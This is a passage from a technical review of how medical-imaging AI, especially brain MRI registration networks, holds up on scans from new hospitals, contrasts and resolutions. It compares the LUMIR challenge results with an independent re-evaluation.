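In the X-ray table, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined images, which looks odd because it scored only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images. On each hospital's images, it did about as well as a network trained only at that hospital.

The explanation is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of all the X-rays with pneumonia in the combined collection, and NIH supplied 80% of those without it. Zech and colleagues tried a rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and it scored 0.861. The rule is useless within either hospital,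 because it gives every image there the same rank, and it can't help with images from Indiana.

A network can exploit this only if it can identify the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do that, and it classified more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images correctly. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark left or right, but the network didn't need it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of about 36 regions, on average. Differences in the machine, the image processing or even the file compression could have been enough.

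To test whether the networks used this cue, the researchers assembled training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When they set the rate to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

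Using a network only in the hospital where it was trained doesn't fully solve the problem. Mount Sinai's emergency department and inpatient wards used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and a network distinguished the two departments' images in all 6,254 test cases. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% vs. 32.8%). Only afterwards, when the researchers looked through the images, did they notice that the emergency department's files had black and white reversed.

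Payette, Steger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Center Fetal Brain Tissue Annotation (FeTA) Challenge 2022 Results*, note that classifiers can distinguish MRI images from different scanners even after careful processing.

### How large the losses are

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) cites the largest count, an earlier review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology. Of these, 81% were less accurate on external data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review that drew its external tests mostly from 2018 and 2019, compared internal and external results in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, with individual results ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss.

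Suleman and colleagues reviewed six CT and MRI studies published between 2022 and 2025 and found a median AUC loss of about 0.03. The median covers only four of the studies because the other two didn't report an AUC. The review is also careless in places. One table lists a study of the nasopharynx, the space behind the nose, as detecting prostate cancer, and the text says external performance was lower in all six studies, although some measures rose.

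The table below gives results for the other five studies, along with cases from *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*, *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* and *Multi-class glioma segmentation on real-world data with missing MRI sequences*. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the network flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the network clears.

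| Task | Measure | Internal | External | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, influenza or neither (chest CT) | AUC | 0.91 | 0.90 | Suleman and colleagues |
| Prostate cancer (MRI) | AUC | 0.95 | 0.91 | Suleman and colleagues |
| Multiple sclerosis lesions (MRI) | AUC | 0.95 | 0.933 | Suleman and colleagues |
| Bone metastases (CT) | Accuracy | 92.3% | 91.1% | Suleman and colleagues |
| Neck fractures (CT) | Sensitivity | 85% | 86% | Suleman and colleagues |
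| Neck fractures (CT) | Specificity | 94% | 70% | Suleman and colleagues |
| Parkinson's disease (MRI) | Accuracy | 96.4% | 98.2% | *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* |
| Uveal melanoma, an eye cancer | AUC | 0.864 | 0.931 | *Imaging-based machine learning* |
| Glioma outlines (MRI) | Dice | 0.86 | 0.93 | *Multi-class glioma segmentation* |
| Glioma outlines (MRI) | Hausdorff distance | 10.07 mm | 13.87 mm | *Multi-class glioma segmentation* |

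A single measure can hide a loss of accuracy. In the external test, on older patients with injuries, the neck-fracture network found the same share of fractures as before, but it would wrongly flag 30 of every 100 people without a fracture, up from 6. On patients from other hospitals, the glioma network's outlines overlapped better with the manual ones, but its largest errors grew.

*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested several models on data from Emory University and from iCAD, a commercial vendor. All of them did worse than on data from their original site, with an average loss in AUC of 0.12. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* pooled results for models that predict whether treatment before surgery has eliminated a tumour. Sensitivity was 0.77 in internal tests and 0.73 in external ones, a difference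 that could be due to chance. Between 2019 and 2026, however, AUCs rose slightly in internal tests and drifted down in external ones. This may mean that newer models don't generalise any better, or that their external tests have become harder.

A network's score on outside data also depends on the patients and the labels. Zech and colleagues point out that a network trained on roughly labelled images could score higher elsewhere if a physician had selected clear examples for the test. In the eye-cancer study, the two groups of patients may have differed in how often the disease developed. A network may therefore score higher at another hospital without being robust, or lower for reasons other than the images' appearance.

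The networks that kept their accuracy often had more varied training data. The glioma study used 1,731 patients for training and internal testing, including 480 from 12 hospitals, far more than the 44 in the 2018 study. In the multiple sclerosis study, training with synthetic lesions raised the external AUC from 0.836 to 0.933. Suleman and colleagues also observed smaller losses after training on data from several centres, but six studies on different diseases can't isolate that effect.

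Many researchers now hope that foundation models, large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks, will generalise better. In *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe better performance across hospitals and scanners as a potential benefit of these models, but warn that a defect in one could spread to every application built on it.

### What carries over to registration

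The images given to a registration network differ between scanners and hospitals in the same ways. If filters can identify the hospital from most parts of an X-ray, similar filters in a registration network can presumably respond to the same features, which would affect later layers as the previous section described.

The pneumonia shortcut, however, has no direct equivalent in registration. A network trained to align images doesn't have to recognise a disease, so information about where the disease is common doesn't help it. Identifying the hospital doesn't help it locate the wall of a ventricle either. Registration also compares two images. If both come from the same unfamiliar scanner, they still resemble each other, so the network has something to match even when neither resembles its training scans.

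This protection may be incomplete. Suppose one hospital in the training set always positions patients with the head tilted slightly further back in the second scan. A network could learn to predict that tilt whenever it detects the hospital's signature, and would then wrongly predict it for a new hospital with similar-looking images. The network would be using the signature much as the pneumonia network used the metal token.

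A loss of accuracy is also harder to notice in registration than in classification or segmentation. A hospital can compare a pneumonia classifier's results with patients' eventual diagnoses, and a clinician can often see on the scan that a segmentation network's outline has missed part of the tumour. In registration, later diagnoses don't show where each arrow in a displacement field should have pointed, and the warped image can look right even when the arrows are wrong. To find out whether a registration network is 2 mm less accurate at a new hospital, someone has to mark matching landmarks in both scans for a reasonable number of patients.

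The sizes of these losses can't be applied to registration either, because a fall of 0.03 in AUC has no equivalent in millimetres of registration error. Segmentation results are easier to compare with registration results because both use Dice scores, but a segmentation network draws the outline itself, whereas a registration network moves an existing one. The classification and segmentation studies are a good reason to test registration networks at other hospitals, but they can't be used to predict the results.

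### Registration networks are seldom tested elsewhere

In *Artificial intelligence in image-guided cervical interventional radiotherapy*, Lancellotta, Rovirosa and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 studies of brachytherapy for cervical cancer, in which clinicians place a radioactive source in or near the tumour through an applicator. Only three of the studies concerned registration, and none of these included independent external validation. Each was a retrospective study at a single centre, and together they included just over 200 patients. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

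The study closest to the radiotherapy example at the start of this report used a network called DIRNet to deform CT scans. DIRNet's Dice scores were 0.96 for the bladder, 0.93 for the rectum and 0.89 for the cervix, and it did better than SimpleElastix, a conventional registration program, on every measure. These results are good, but DIRNet was not tested at a second hospital, so nobody knows whether it would do as well there.

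Another study aligned the applicator with MRI scans in under 30 seconds, with an error of 0.7 mm. The researchers obtained that figure using the applicator's reference outline rather than their network's outlines, which had a Dice score of only 0.70. In the third study, a network predicted from an earlier MRI scan how the applicator would deform the uterus, which moved by 25 mm on average. With shifts of that size, errors could be large if another hospital uses a different applicator or inserts it differently.

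Two of the three studies also used clinicians' manual outlines as the reference. These outlines vary between clinicians, so even an external test would need both hospitals to mark the anatomy consistently.

Three studies from one narrow field can't show how often registration researchers in general test their networks on data from elsewhere. External testing is often missing for other imaging tasks too. In the same review, none of the seven studies on locating applicators and needles had independent external validation, and 17 of the 25 segmentation studies had a high risk of bias, mainly because they lacked it. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found external tests in only 40 of 213 studies, and most of those used another public benchmark, sometimes a different year's edition of the same one. By contrast, *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready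 for Clinical Use?* found external validation in 69 studies, or 75.8% of its sample. The share evidently depends a good deal on which studies a review includes and what it counts as external.

Brain registration has had more external testing than the cervical field, largely because public competitions such as LUMIR include scans from sources outside the training set. But the LUMIR organisers preprocessed those scans for the networks, and a new hospital would have to do the same preprocessing itself.

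## What happens when the scanner, hospital or MRI contrast changes?

In 2024, Jena, Sethi and colleagues trained several registration networks on OASIS, a collection of T1-weighted brain scans, and tested them without retraining on four other such collections. The organ and the contrast stayed the same, so this is about the mildest change a network would meet in a new hospital. On new OASIS scans, the networks trained with anatomical labels aligned the labelled structures better than iterative methods did. On the other four collections, they lost that advantage and did worse than networks trained on images alone.

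These networks were trained on one small collection, and a larger, more varied one might have helped. The LUMIR competition, held later the same year, used a training set about nine times as large. Its organisers found that learned methods led on new sites and diseases, and mostly still led on new contrasts, though with lower scores. In an independent re-evaluation, however, a leading network fell far behind iterative methods on new contrasts.

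### How LUMIR compared the methods

The 3,384 training scans are all T1-weighted and come from healthy people at more than 60 imaging centres. They form more than 5.5 million possible pairs. Eleven teams reached the final evaluation, ten with networks and one with VROC, an iterative program that its team had tuned for the competition. Chen and colleagues added ten established methods, for a total of 16 learned and five iterative methods. They trained the networks VFA, VoxelMorph and TransMorph on the LUMIR scans, and used the other networks with their developers' published weights.

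The winner was honkamj, by Joel Honkamaa and Pekka Marttinen of Aalto University. It deforms each image halfway towards the other and combines the two deformations, so swapping the images gives almost exactly the reverse deformation. MadeForLife, from a team at Canon Medical Systems in China, came second.

After the competition, the organisers ran all 21 methods on scans from other sources. The teams had already handed in their programs, so they couldn't adjust them to these scans. The organisers scored the results with SLANT, a segmentation network that divides the brain into 133 structures. They used a statistical test to compare each method with every other on the same image pairs, then ranked the methods by how many comparisons they won. A small but consistent lead is enough to win a comparison, so the ranks can exaggerate differences. On the familiar test scans, for example, VFA came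 fourth and FireANTs, in its Greedy mode, came twelfth, but their Dice scores differed by only 0.025.

The table gives average Dice scores for pairs of scans from different people. NIMH is the US National Institute of Mental Health, which scanned healthy adult volunteers, and ADNI is a large study of Alzheimer's disease. The last column shows the overlap before any deformable registration.

| Scans | honkamj | MadeForLife | VFA | VoxelMorph | FireANTs Greedy | ANTs SyN | No deformation |
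|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar test set, T1 | 0.785 | 0.778 | 0.777 | 0.714 | 0.752 | 0.703 | 0.555 |
| NIMH, T1 | 0.783 | 0.781 | 0.777 | 0.723 | 0.752 | 0.744 | 0.553 |
| Children with ADHD, T1 | 0.778 | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.715 | 0.750 | 0.734 | 0.582 |
| ADNI, T1, 1.5 tesla | 0.774 | 0.772 | 0.764 | 0.704 | 0.741 | 0.731 | 0.520 |
| ADNI, T1, 3 tesla | 0.777 | 0.774 | 0.768 | 0.703 | 0.742 | 0.739 | 0.522 |
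| NIMH, T2 | 0.729 | 0.735 | 0.705 | 0.665 | 0.723 | 0.714 | 0.553 |
| NIMH, T2* | 0.651 | 0.664 | 0.642 | 0.627 | 0.649 | 0.656 | 0.552 |
| NIMH, FLAIR | 0.662 | 0.673 | 0.652 | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.657 | 0.552 |

### New sites, ages and diseases

The top four networks stayed about as accurate on T1-weighted scans from NIMH. Their average Dice scores changed by at most 0.003, and some rose.

Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) seldom changes an individual's brain in ways visible on a structural MRI scan. The organisers included this collection of scans from children aged 8 to 12 because the training set had few scans from that age group and because children's brains differ from adults'. The best networks' scores fell by less than 0.01.

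The ADNI scans are a harder test, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and enlarges the ventricles. honkamj scored 0.774 on the 1.5-tesla scans, 0.011 lower than on the familiar test set. The score for FireANTs Greedy also fell by 0.011. FireANTs Greedy is an iterative method with no training set, so its drop is a rough measure of how much harder the new pairs are for any method. honkamj's score fell no further than that, so there is no sign that the unfamiliar anatomy made the network less accurate in itself. However, an average over 133 structures could hide a poor result in the ventricles, where what a network learned about deformations in training would matter most.

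ANTs was the only iterative method with a surprising result. It scored 0.703 on the familiar test set and 0.744 on the NIMH scans, although it doesn't learn from training images and so neither set is more familiar to it. Its scores on the familiar set also varied about twice as much as those of most other methods, so it may have failed on some of those pairs or been run with settings that didn't suit them. Its rank of 20th out of 21 on that set probably doesn't reflect how well ANTs can perform.

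Hand-tuning an iterative program can also fit it too closely to one task. The VROC team had tuned its program to match one person's brain to another's. On pairs of ADNI patients scanned at 1.5 tesla, VROC scored 0.753 and FireANTs Greedy scored 0.741. When the organisers used VROC to match a standard template to the same patients, its score fell to 0.649, while FireANTs Greedy scored 0.751.

### Unfamiliar contrasts

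The organisers then tested T2-weighted, T2*-weighted and FLAIR scans from NIMH. Both scans in each pair had the same contrast. Every method did worse than on T1-weighted scans from the same source, except deedsBCV, an iterative method that scored 0.698 on T2 and 0.692 on T1. It uses a version of MIND instead of comparing brightness directly, which may have helped.

Accuracy dropped substantially on T2* and FLAIR scans. On T1, honkamj raised the overlap from 0.553 to 0.783, but on T2* only from 0.552 to 0.651, less than half the improvement. Iterative methods also performed poorly on T2* and FLAIR, probably because these scans have faint tissue borders and thick slices.

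The best network beat the best iterative method by 0.019 in average Dice score on T1, but by only 0.010 on T2, 0.008 on T2* and 0.016 on FLAIR. Chen and colleagues' statement that iterative methods stayed outside the top ten on the zero-shot tasks is true only of rankings that pool several collections. On T2* alone, ANTs, an iterative method, tied for second place behind MadeForLife.

The networks' ranking also changed. honkamj fell from first on T1 to seventh on T2*. VFA had one of the highest Dice scores on T1 but came 16th of the 21 methods on T2. SynthMorph, a network trained on synthetic images with random contrasts, was near the bottom on T1 but had the smallest boundary errors of any method on T2*. A hospital therefore couldn't choose a network for T2* scans from its T1 results.

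### The re-evaluation

Jena and colleagues found the LUMIR results on new contrasts implausible. They accept that a special design might separate anatomy from contrast, but they would expect only a few networks to have such a design, yet LUMIR reported good results from many designs trained on T1-weighted scans alone. They also ask whether anyone would expect the same from networks for lung or abdominal CT. However, they describe LUMIR as claiming that all the networks beat the iterative methods on all unfamiliar contrasts. The LUMIR tables don't support a claim that strong, because VoxelMorph did worse than FireANTs Greedy on every unfamiliar contrast.

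Jena and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with VFA and the two modes of FireANTs, Greedy and SyN. For T1, they used scans of 100 NIMH volunteers, which give 9,900 ordered pairs. For each of the other contrasts, they drew 5,000 random pairs from 438 NIMH scans. They published the work in July 2026 in the proceedings of Medical Imaging with Deep Learning, a research conference, but the scores here are from the December 2025 preprint.

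They also used three sets of labels on the T1-weighted scans. The first came from SLANT, the tool LUMIR had used. The second came from SynthSeg, a segmentation network trained to handle many contrasts, which outlines the deep structures separately but treats the cortex of each hemisphere as one piece. The third came from DeepAtropos, which divides the brain into only six parts. The table shows average Dice scores, with standard deviations across pairs in brackets.

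| Contrast | Labels | FireANTs Greedy | FireANTs SyN | VFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | SLANT | 0.729 (0.055) | 0.709 (0.118) | 0.595 (0.170) |
| T1 | SynthSeg | 0.836 (0.023) | 0.830 (0.118) | 0.823 (0.093) |
| T1 | DeepAtropos | 0.872 (0.022) | 0.851 (0.084) | 0.876 (0.051) |
| T2 | SynthSeg | 0.796 (0.029) | 0.820 (0.021) | 0.552 (0.179) |
| T2* | SynthSeg | 0.701 (0.061) | 0.716 (0.061) | 0.607 (0.129) |
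| FLAIR | SynthSeg | 0.705 (0.073) | 0.666 (0.125) | 0.637 (0.151) |

On T1 images, VFA nearly matched FireANTs with the SynthSeg labels and was slightly ahead with the DeepAtropos labels, although the paper's text describes it as slightly behind on the latter. Its median score with SynthSeg was 0.858, against 0.838 for FireANTs Greedy, so VFA did better on a typical pair. A minority of poor results pulled its average down, which matters to a hospital because it needs each patient's registration to be right.

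VFA's average score fell by 0.270 from T1 to T2, while SyN's fell by only 0.010. VFA came last on T2, T2* and FLAIR, with the widest margin on T2.

### What Cohen's d adds

With thousands of image pairs, a statistical test will detect almost any difference, however trivial. Jena and colleagues therefore report Cohen's d, which expresses a difference relative to the variation in the scores:

d = (average of one method − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

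By convention, a Cohen's d of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Versions of the formula use different standard deviations, but dividing by VFA's standard deviation on each contrast gives values close to the paper's. On T2, SyN led VFA by 0.268, and VFA's standard deviation was 0.179, so d is about 1.5. On T2*, Greedy led VFA by 0.094, so d is about 0.7.

The abstract gives a range of 0.7 to 1.5 for all three contrasts, but the body of the paper gives it only for T2 and T2*. FLAIR seems to fall below that range, since the same calculation gives about 0.45 against Greedy and 0.2 against SyN. The evidence that VFA is worse than iterative methods is therefore fairly weak for FLAIR.

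Jena and colleagues are only partly right to treat a high d as evidence of practical importance. Because d rises when scores vary little, it can't show whether an error would matter to a patient. In LUMIR, VFA beat FireANTs Greedy on the NIMH T1 scans by 0.025 in overlap, and VFA's standard deviation there was only 0.012, which makes d about 2. That is larger than any d in the re-evaluation's T2 results, where the differences in overlap were more than ten times as big. The raw fall in overlap on T2 is better evidence, and it is large.

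### How far apart the results are

Iterative methods also do worse on these contrasts, so the useful comparison is how much more a network's score falls than theirs. The table shows how much each method's average Dice score fell from its score on T1 images. In the re-evaluation, the T1 scores come from fewer people than the scores for the other contrasts.

| Study and method | T2 | T2* | FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
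| LUMIR, FireANTs Greedy | 0.029 | 0.103 | 0.100 |
| LUMIR, MadeForLife | 0.046 | 0.117 | 0.108 |
| LUMIR, VFA | 0.072 | 0.135 | 0.125 |
| Re-evaluation, FireANTs Greedy | 0.040 | 0.134 | 0.131 |
| Re-evaluation, VFA | 0.270 | 0.216 | 0.185 |

In both studies, VFA lost more than FireANTs Greedy on every unfamiliar contrast, but the size of the gap differed between them. On T2, VFA's extra loss was 0.043 in LUMIR and 0.231 in the re-evaluation.

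In both studies, VFA's extra loss was largest on T2 and smallest on FLAIR. This fits the explanation above about early layers, because fluid is dark on FLAIR but bright on T2, so on FLAIR at least the border between fluid and brain looks more like it did in training. Neither team tested this explanation.

Jena and colleagues say that VFA beat the iterative methods on unfamiliar contrasts in LUMIR, and that their own results show the reverse. But in LUMIR's current tables, VFA's average Dice score was lower than that of FireANTs Greedy on T2 and T2*, and equal to it on FLAIR. ANTs scored higher than VFA on all three.

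### Why the scores for VFA differ

The strangest discrepancy is on T1 scans, so unfamiliar contrast can't explain it. With SLANT labels on NIMH scans, VFA scored 0.777 in LUMIR and 0.595 in the re-evaluation. The second score isn't much better than the 0.553 measured in LUMIR with no deformation. Jena and colleagues say they can only speculate about the reason, but suggest differences in preprocessing and label interpolation.

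A general fault in the scans or labels is unlikely, because FireANTs Greedy scored almost the same in both studies, 0.752 in LUMIR and 0.729 in the re-evaluation. Whatever went wrong affected VFA much more. VFA still scored 0.823 on the same pairs with the SynthSeg labels, so it seems to have put the large structures in roughly the right place and missed many of the small ones. Jena and colleagues conclude that networks like VFA may struggle with finely divided labels, but VFA was among the best methods on those same labels in LUMIR.

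Interpolation can't explain the gap in any simple way. When the software warps a label map, it can copy the nearest label, or it can blend each structure's mask between neighbouring voxels and pick the structure with the highest value. Copying gives blocky edges, which greatly reduce overlap for small structures. When Jena and colleagues switched VFA from blending to copying, its SLANT score dropped by about 0.10. They used blending for their published results, so if the LUMIR organisers used copying, the organisers' score for VFA should have been lower than the re-evaluation's, but it was 0.182 higher.

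Preprocessing is a more plausible explanation. VFA's scores on these scans had a standard deviation of 0.012 in LUMIR, where it aligned nearly every pair about equally well, but 0.170 in the re-evaluation. The scores of SyN, which isn't trained, also varied far more in the re-evaluation (0.118 vs. 0.017 in LUMIR), which suggests that some of the pairs were harder or less evenly prepared. For the NIMH scans, the main text of the re-evaluation's preprint mentions resampling and cropping, but not the skull removal and template alignment used in LUMIR. If the cropped scans still differed from those VFA was trained on, the mismatch could have hurt VFA more than FireANTs, but nobody has shown that it did.

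The same doubt applies to the T2 result. If VFA was already working under poor conditions on T1, those conditions may explain some of its collapse on T2. But VFA did well on T1 with the SynthSeg labels, which were also used for T2, so the change in contrast must have contributed something, though it is unclear how much.

### Whether the labels were fair

The two teams also labelled the unfamiliar contrasts differently. The LUMIR organisers ran SLANT on each volunteer's T1-weighted scan and transferred the labels to the same person's T2, T2* and FLAIR scans, which were already aligned with it. Jena and colleagues ran SynthSeg directly on each contrast.

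Critics object to SLANT partly because its developers trained it on only 45 T1-weighted scans, so it may not work on other contrasts. This doesn't affect the LUMIR contrast results, since the organisers never ran SLANT on those scans. Their more serious objection is that most of SLANT's 133 structures are patches of cortex, and many of the borders between them follow anatomical convention, with tissue that looks the same on both sides. If a registration slides the cortex 3 mm along its own surface, the images may match just as well even though the patches no longer line up. Scores on such labels therefore depend partly on borders that no method can detect from the images.

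Chen and colleagues reasonably reply that fine labels make Dice a stricter test of registration, and that if SLANT makes the same mistake in both scans, a good registration should still line up the mislabelled regions. They also cite their landmarks as a check that doesn't depend on segmentation, but the landmarks cover only the familiar test set, and all of the LUMIR results on new sites and contrasts rely on automatic labels. On the familiar set, Dice scores and landmark errors were only weakly correlated (−0.05 to −0.35, depending on the method), though the organisers caution that the landmarks were sparse and didn't correspond to the labelled structures.

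SynthSeg's errors could change with the contrast, but the same errors would affect all three methods in the re-evaluation. VFA scored 0.705 on T2 with LUMIR's fine labels and 0.552 with the re-evaluation's coarser ones. Coarse labels usually give higher scores, so the choice of labels makes the gap harder to explain.

### One network can't represent sixteen

The re-evaluation tested only one network, VFA, which was a natural choice because it came fourth on LUMIR's familiar test set. However, VFA was one of the weaker networks on T2. In LUMIR, its score fell by 0.072 between T1 and T2, compared with 0.046 for MadeForLife and 0.054 for honkamj. Both stayed ahead of every iterative method on T2.

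Even if the re-evaluation is right about VFA, its data don't fully support its general conclusion that deep-learning methods do not generalise to unfamiliar contrasts. The results show that a network with excellent T1 results can fail badly on T2, at least with preprocessing that a competent outside team considered reasonable, but they can't show that MadeForLife would also fail on T2.

### Instrumentation bias

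Jena and colleagues call it instrumentation bias when the set-up of a comparison favours one kind of method. Jena, Sethi and colleagues had criticised poorly tuned baselines in 2024, and *The LUMirage* describes three more sources of bias. Researchers may give an iterative method two scans with different contrasts and a similarity measure that can't handle the difference. They may shrink the scans to fit the networks' memory limits, which takes away an advantage of iterative methods. Or they may score the results on borders that the images don't show.

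The first of these doesn't apply to the LUMIR contrast tests, because each pair had matching contrast. There is also little sign that the organisers put FireANTs at a disadvantage on T1. With SLANT labels on NIMH scans, they got a higher score from it than its developers did. In their acknowledgements, they thank Rohit Jena, the re-evaluation's lead author, for advice on setting up baseline methods.

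The re-evaluation has possible biases of its own. It tested a rival team's network, VFA, in conditions that may not match its training. The evaluators would answer that a hospital's scans won't match the training conditions either, and that a practitioner may not know what those conditions were. That makes it a fair test of how VFA performs for such a user, but it doesn't isolate the effect of contrast. The T1 results, however, exclude the lowest 5% of each method's scores, which probably helped VFA because it had more very poor scores.

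Both teams have a stake in the outcome. The LUMIR team includes the developers of VFA and TransMorph and the competition's entrants, but also the developers of VROC and deedsBCV, which are iterative. Jena and colleagues, who wrote *The LUMirage*, developed FireANTs, and one of them, James Gee, helped to develop SyN. These interests don't make either team's numbers wrong, but the best evidence would come from someone who developed none of these methods. Jena and colleagues have at least published their preprocessing and scoring code, and they complain that LUMIR doesn't describe its labelling and evaluation in enough detail to reproduce.

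### What the LUMIR organisers now concede

In the current version of the LUMIR paper, Chen and colleagues say that networks trained only on T1-weighted scans are not yet robust enough for every unfamiliar task, and they call generalisation to new contrasts an open problem. They describe their results as trends in their data, not as evidence of universal robustness. An earlier version said that these networks performed exceptionally well on other contrasts and resolutions, and suggested that special training for unfamiliar contrasts might become less important.

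They also acknowledge that they tested no severe disease. Alzheimer's disease changes the size and shape of brain structures, but the same structures are still there. With a large tumour that may no longer be true, and it may not even be clear what a correct registration would be. For instance, if two patients have tumours in different parts of the brain, the software should not move one tumour onto the other.

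The LUMIR organisers still report that the best networks beat the best iterative methods on most of the new scans. For T1-weighted scans, the re-evaluation gives little reason to doubt that networks can at least keep up, and with the coarser labels it found VFA about level with FireANTs. The two papers agree more about changes in contrast than their titles suggest. Both report that accuracy falls, and that it falls further for VFA than for FireANTs. Whether the best networks keep a small lead or lose it depends on results that only the LUMIR organisers have produced.

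### Matching one contrast to another

Neither paper tested the registration of a T1-weighted scan to a T2-weighted one. In LUMIR, MadeForLife scored 0.735 on pairs in which both scans were T2-weighted, which does not show how well the network would match a T2-weighted scan to a T1-weighted template. Chen and colleagues expect performance to fall substantially on pairs with different contrasts.

There is good reason to agree with them, because all the networks entered in LUMIR were trained on pairs of scans in which a given tissue looked much the same. Shao and Joshi's networks were trained on similarly matched pairs and failed on recoloured shapes. Someone using an iterative method can at least switch the similarity measure to mutual information or MIND.

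Clinics can sometimes avoid the problem by having the network register only the contrast it was trained on. Jena and colleagues point out that hospitals routinely combine several contrasts. If a patient had a T1-weighted and a FLAIR scan in the same session, a rigid alignment between the two is usually enough. A network trained on T1-weighted scans can then register the patient's T1-weighted scan to another T1-weighted scan, and the software can apply the same displacement field to the FLAIR scan.

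## What happens when resolution, field of view or preprocessing changes?

The LUMIR organisers gave every new scan the same preprocessing as the training scans. Besides the steps described earlier, this included correcting the shading left by the MRI coil and cropping the scans to the same size. Chen and colleagues now say that the good results on new scans are "conditional on consistent preprocessing" and not an inherent property of the networks. A hospital that skips or changes one of these steps is using the network in conditions that LUMIR didn't test. In the few experiments that varied such conditions, the effects ranged from no change to the network being unable to run.

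### What resampling to 1 mm hides

Voxel spacing is the distance between the centres of neighbouring voxels. A scan is isotropic if the spacing is the same in all three directions and anisotropic if it isn't. Thick slices are the usual cause of anisotropy. If voxels are 1 mm apart within a slice and the slices are 5 mm apart, software that resamples the scan to 1 mm has to create four new slices in each gap, usually by blending the slices on either side. Where the brightness is 80 in one slice and 40 in the next, the new slices get values of 72, 64, 56 and 48. The real tissue may change abruptly somewhere in the gap, but the resampled scan shows only a gradual change, so no registration method can recover the border's position from it.

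The T2*-weighted and FLAIR scans in LUMIR typically had thick slices, and the organisers resampled every scan to the training set's voxel spacing before giving it to a network. Tests on these scans therefore cover missing detail but not unfamiliar voxel spacing.

Resampling finer scans to a lower resolution discards detail. In *The LUMirage*, Jena and colleagues count this downsampling as a source of instrumentation bias. They call it an intentional weakening of iterative methods, which they say practitioners would almost always want to run at the highest resolution possible. "Intentional" seems unfair, since the LUMIR organisers had an ordinary reason for using one format, but the objection matters if iterative methods do better with the extra detail.

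### The 9.4-tesla scans

Jena and colleagues tested this on UltraCortex, the collection of 9.4-tesla brain scans that LUMIR also used. The original voxels measure 0.6 to 0.8 mm. Twelve of the volunteers have manual outlines of the grey and white matter in each hemisphere, for four labels in total. The researchers affinely aligned all twelve scans to one volunteer's scan at 0.6 mm. The twelve scans form 132 ordered pairs.

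At that resolution, VFA ran out of memory on a 48 GB graphics processor. A network has to hold its layers' outputs in memory, and these are much larger than the scan. A box of 160 by 192 by 224 mm contains 6.9 million voxels at 1 mm and about 32 million at 0.6 mm. If a layer produces 32 four-byte numbers per voxel, its output needs 0.9 GB at 1 mm and 4.1 GB at 0.6 mm, and a network has many layers. FireANTs has no such layers and registered the full-resolution scans in seconds.

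Jena and colleagues then resampled the scans and labels to 1 mm so they could include VFA. The table shows average Dice scores. MP-RAGE and MP2RAGE are T1-weighted scans with very different brightness distributions.

| Scans in the pair | Pairs | VFA, 1 mm | Greedy, 1 mm | SyN, 1 mm | Greedy, 0.6 mm | SyN, 0.6 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both MP-RAGE | 6 | 0.648 | 0.788 | 0.787 | 0.804 | 0.803 |
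| One of each | 54 | 0.535 | 0.674 | 0.685 | 0.679 | 0.710 |
| Both MP2RAGE | 72 | 0.706 | 0.836 | 0.831 | 0.860 | 0.857 |
| All pairs | 132 | 0.633 | 0.768 | 0.769 | 0.784 | 0.794 |

The two FireANTs modes gained 0.016 and 0.025 in overlap from the finer scans. Some of this gain may come from the scoring, because the labels were also coarser at 1 mm. The cortex is about 3 mm thick, so rounding its borders to the nearest millimetre changes the overlap noticeably. Full resolution seems to help iterative methods, but only slightly on these labels.

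VFA's deficit was far larger, about 0.135 against both FireANTs modes. Resolution can't be the direct cause, because all three methods registered the same 1 mm scans and VFA was trained at that spacing. Mixing sequences doesn't explain the deficit either, even though only FireANTs could switch to MIND for mixed pairs. VFA trailed the Greedy mode by 0.139 on mixed pairs, which were harder for every method, and by similar amounts on MP-RAGE pairs (0.140) and MP2RAGE pairs (0.130).

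The 9.4-tesla scanner alone probably doesn't explain this ranking. In LUMIR, Chen and colleagues tested the same methods on scans of 78 people from this collection, also at 1 mm, and got the opposite order, with 0.741 for VFA and 0.712 for FireANTs Greedy. LUMIR used labels from SLANT instead of manual outlines. Jena and colleagues found that SLANT performs poorly on these scans, which is a good reason to prefer the manual outlines. Still, poor labels would be more likely to lower every method's score than to put VFA ahead.

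The main remaining explanation is how the scans were prepared. For this test, Jena and colleagues describe affine alignment to a volunteer's scan and resampling, but do not mention cropping. Their next experiment suggests that cropping strongly affects VFA's performance.

### A margin of empty space

When Jena and colleagues first ran VFA on the NIMH T1-weighted scans, it did much worse than they expected. It did far better after they cropped the scans from 208 by 256 by 256 voxels to 192 by 160 by 224. The network, volunteers, voxel spacing (1 mm) and labelling tool (SynthSeg) were the same in both runs. Cropping also helped on T2, T2* and FLAIR scans. Jena and colleagues call the result on uncropped scans a catastrophic failure, and they present the scores only as a plot. They ran this comparison only on VFA, so it doesn't measure how much cropping would affect FireANTs, though they say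 iterative methods don't have this limitation.

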